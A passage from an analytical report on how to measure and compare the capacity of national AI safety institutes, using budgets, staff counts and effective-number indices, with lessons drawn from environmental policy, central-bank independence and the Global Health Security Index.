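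The effective number measures only how evenly capacity is spread, so five institutes with equally little capacity would also have an effective number of 5. It falls when the largest institute grows, even though total testing capacity rises. It therefore needs to appear beside the capacity-weighted count or the total budget.

### The result with real budgets and staff

Using the budgets and staff figures tabulated earlier, with equal weights, the scores are as follows.

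| Institute | Money score | Technical staff score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| US | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Japan | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Canada | 0.42 | Unknown | — | — |
| Australia | 0.36 | Unknown | — | — |

The American and Japanese staff scores use total staff (30 and 31 people). If half of each institute's staff were technical, both scores would be about 0.59. The American count is for 2024 and is about half the latest estimate.

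For the three institutes with both scores, the capacity-weighted count is 2.0 under the geometric mean. Giving money 80 per cent of the weight lowers it to 1.8, and giving staff 80 per cent raises it to 2.2. The order of the institutes stays the same, but the American score goes from about twice the Japanese one to only a fifth higher. Changing the floor matters about as much as changing the weights, since lowering the floor for money from $1 million to $100,000 raises the count from 2.0 to 2.3.

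Missing data have a much larger effect. Seven of the twelve bodies on the roll have no usable budget figure, and Canada and Australia have no headcount figure. The next table uses an equally weighted geometric mean and treats the missing figures in four ways.

| Treatment of unknown figures | Bodies included | Capacity-weighted count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every unknown as zero | 12 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
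| Use only known figures, and leave out the seven bodies without a budget | 5 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Assume the unknown scores equal the American ones | 12 | 7.3 | 0.39 |
| Assume the highest possible scores | 12 | 10.2 | 0.15 |

The last treatment is unrealistic, because it gives the Kenyan office full British capacity, but it shows how little the published figures rule out on their own. Counting unknowns as zero is also wrong for some bodies, such as the EU AI Office, which had 40 people working on AI safety in 2026. Leaving bodies out assumes that they resemble the five with known budgets, but institutes with no published budget are probably weaker on average. A realistic gap for all twelve therefore lies somewhere between 0.45 and 0.84, and the data are too limited to justify a single figure.

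The effective number is easier to calculate because it needs only one kind of data.

| Figures used | Number of bodies | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| The five known budgets | 5 | 1.7 |
| The same, with Britain at $134 million | 5 | 1.4 |
| The same, with Japan at $20 million | 5 | 2.1 |
| The five known budgets, plus $7 million for each of the other seven | 12 | 3.4 |
| The five known budgets, plus $10 million for each of the other seven | 12 | 4.2 |
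| Staff of the British, American and Japanese institutes, with the US at 30 | 3 | 2.2 |
| The same, with the US at 60 | 3 | 2.5 |

The higher British and Japanese figures assume that each government spreads its extra money over three years. The $7 million and $10 million figures for the other seven bodies are taken from the Canadian and American budgets. If the seven had no money, the effective number would stay at 1.7, because institutes without money don't affect it.

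Some evidence supports a middling guess in one of the seven cases. The table in *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists the Singapore centre's set-up funding as $37 million. Spread over five years, this would be $7.4 million a year, close to Canada's budget. Adding that annual figure to the known budgets would raise their effective number from 1.7 to 1.9.

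Sources disagree about the American budget, but the differences barely change the effective number. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to congressional appropriators, gives $10 million, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million, and IFP, a Washington think tank, gives $15 million for operations. The effective number is 1.7 with either of the lower figures and 1.8 with the highest. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would have a larger effect. According to NIST, it would raise the centre's funding to $28 million, which would increase the effective number to 2.1.

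Staff are spread more evenly than money. For the British, American and Japanese institutes alone, the effective number is 1.3 by budget and at least 2.2 by staff, counting all staff at the American and Japanese institutes. Including non-technical staff may account for part of the difference. If only half of the American and Japanese staff were technical, the effective number would be 1.6.

An analyst should calculate the effective number from the original amounts, not from the logarithmic scores. The geometric means above would give an effective number of 2.6 for the same three institutes, because taking logarithms shrinks the differences that the effective number is supposed to measure.

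### How other fields separated names from substance

Researchers on environmental policy had a similar problem when they compared countries by the number of laws they had passed. In *Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts* (2012), Christoph Knill, Kai Schulze and Jale Tosun distinguished policy density, the number of policies and instruments a country has, from policy intensity, how strict they are and how much they cover. A country that adds ten weak rules increases its policy density without doing much about pollution.

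*Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) scores the intensity of each climate policy by rating its objectives, scope, budget, implementation, monitoring and fit with other policies. It then adds up the scores for each country, much as a capacity-weighted count adds up institutes. This is a clear improvement on counting laws, but the ratings still depend largely on official documents, so a policy can score well for a strict monitoring clause even if the ministry never sends an inspector.

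AI policy already shows a gap between density and intensity. The EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that, between the two editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average number of topics that national frameworks covered rose by 88 per cent in the Global South, from 2.5 to 4.7. In the Global North it rose by 35 per cent, from 8.2 to 11.1. The South is catching up by density, but 78 per cent of its frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the North. If those percentages applied evenly to all topics, the North would cover 2.4 times as many topics as the South overall, but about six times as many with binding rules.

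In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. To measure independence in practice, they also recorded how often each bank's governor changed, on the theory that a governor who can easily lose the job isn't independent. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not go with lower inflation, but less frequent changes of governor did. A study of the laws alone would have missed the relationship between independence and inflation in developing countries, where law and practice differed most.

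Turnover of governors is an imperfect measure of a central bank's independence, because a governor may keep the job for years by obeying the finance minister. Inflation may also cause turnover, if governments dismiss governors when prices rise. Still, the measure is easy to apply to AI safety institutes. At least three people headed the American centre in 2026, one of them for only four days. This suggests that the centre is less independent than its place inside a standards agency would imply.

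### When Covid-19 tested a ranking

The Global Health Security Index shows that a high capacity score does not guarantee good results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. In October 2019 it ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second with 77.9. Within months both were recording some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries.

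Abbey and colleagues found that the rankings did not predict how well OECD countries coped in the first months of the pandemic (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, 2020). One possible reason is that averaging hid important weaknesses. The United States ranked first overall but 175th for access to health care. The index also measured what a country could do, and a laboratory network is of limited use if political leaders ignore its results.

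Later work was more favorable to the index. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) found that better-prepared countries had lower death rates after correcting for differences in reporting and age. Countries with good laboratories find and report more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, who were more likely to die of Covid-19. Some of the researchers had helped to build the index, which gave them an interest in the result, but their corrections were reasonable.

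The ranking was a poor guide to which rich country would do best, but it contained some information about preparedness across the world. An AI capacity index could have the same problem with raw data. Britain's institute looks harder for dangerous behaviour in models than most others do, so it will report more of it. Judging institutes by the number of incidents reported in their countries would give the best ones worse scores because they look harder.

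### Objections to a single score

The most common objection to composite scores is that their weights are arbitrary. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second, on the same data, with weights based on experts' comparisons of the indicators. The OECD accepts that no objective weights exist, and recommends publishing the method and testing how much the results depend on it. In the index of AI safety institutes, Britain ranks first however the weight is divided between money and staff, but the size of its lead depends on arbitrary choices.

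Money and staff also partly measure the same thing, because institutes spend much of their money on salaries. An index that includes both may count an institute's size twice. But the handbook warns against automatically dropping one of two closely related indicators. It gives the example of businesses that use the internet and businesses that have a website. These measures had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but each could still describe a different aspect of how businesses used technology. Money and staff can likewise describe different aspects of an institute, since funding often arrives well before staff.

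Results would be better evidence than inputs if they were comparable. Kore and Dhawan suggest judging institutes by their influence on policy and industry, their scientific contributions and their cooperation with others. These are the right goals, but an outsider can hardly tell how much of a policy change is due to an institute. Counting tests is simpler but not much more reliable. DSIT says that the British institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while the American centre has reportedly carried out more than 40 evaluations. These figures are hardly comparable, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, yet dividing them by the institutes' budgets would make the American centre look over ten times as productive.

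Borrowed capacity can also end up in two countries' scores. If Canada uses British supercomputer time, both governments could list it as their own. The borrowed hours should count when judging what Canada's institute can do this year, but a world total should include them only once, under the country that owns the machine. Free software such as Inspect needs a different rule, because one institute's use of it doesn't stop another from using it. Since every institute can download the software, it makes sense to score them on whether they have staff who can run and adapt it.

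A published score also gives governments a reason to improve the score instead of the institute. Headcounts are especially easy to inflate. A ministry could include people who also hold other posts, as Japan's figure already does, or count policy advisers as technical staff. It could also publicize its hiring targets, which a careless table could confuse with actual staff numbers. Japan's Cabinet Office prints both for the British and American institutes, with targets of 300 and 80 staff, but labels them clearly. The World Bank had a more serious problem with *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company. It ended the ranking in 2021 after investigations into improper changes to several countries' data, including China's.

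Outside checks would reduce this risk. For instance, an index could count only technical staff whose names or job descriptions are public, or only tests with a named model and a date. Such rules would be unfair to institutes that do classified work, so a secret test should count as unknown rather than zero.

### Showing the measures side by side

The simplest alternative is to publish each measure separately. Britain's row would show a budget of $80 million, more than 100 technical staff, no power to compel developers, and its own tests before release. The EU AI Office's row would show no firm budget for safety work, 40 safety staff, full legal power over developers, and participation in joint exercises. Readers could then see that the two bodies have different strengths, which an average would hide.

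Separate measures also suit institutes designed for different purposes. In its April plan, Japan's Cabinet Office sorts foreign institutes into three models: Britain and the United States build testing ability inside government, the EU relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source tools and research communities. A score based on money and staff favours the British and American model. Combining the three models into one score requires deciding how many testers a legal power is worth, and there is no good way to decide that.

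The drawback of keeping the columns separate is that people like a single number and will often make their own. The handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who value a summary figure because it attracts journalists and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators. Without an agreed summary, a minister can cite only the column in which the country does best. But four columns for twelve bodies are easy to read, and it is harder to mislead people who can see the other three.

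Counts of AI safety institutes should present the separate measures first and mark unknown values as unknown. With so few institutes, a ranking would save readers little time, and the many unknown values would make it unreliable. The effective number of institutes by budget is a useful addition if the number of missing budgets appears next to it, because it is easy to check and needs no weights. A composite score is better used only to test whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions.

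Researchers can also use more than one definition of adoption. In the example of the 40 countries, they could run the same analysis twice, once on which governments founded an institute and once on which institutes can test a model. Summit attendance would predict the first outcome but not the second. Reliable headcounts for the institutes that lack them would improve such work more than better formulas would, because adding the missing figures changes the results far more than adjusting the weights does.
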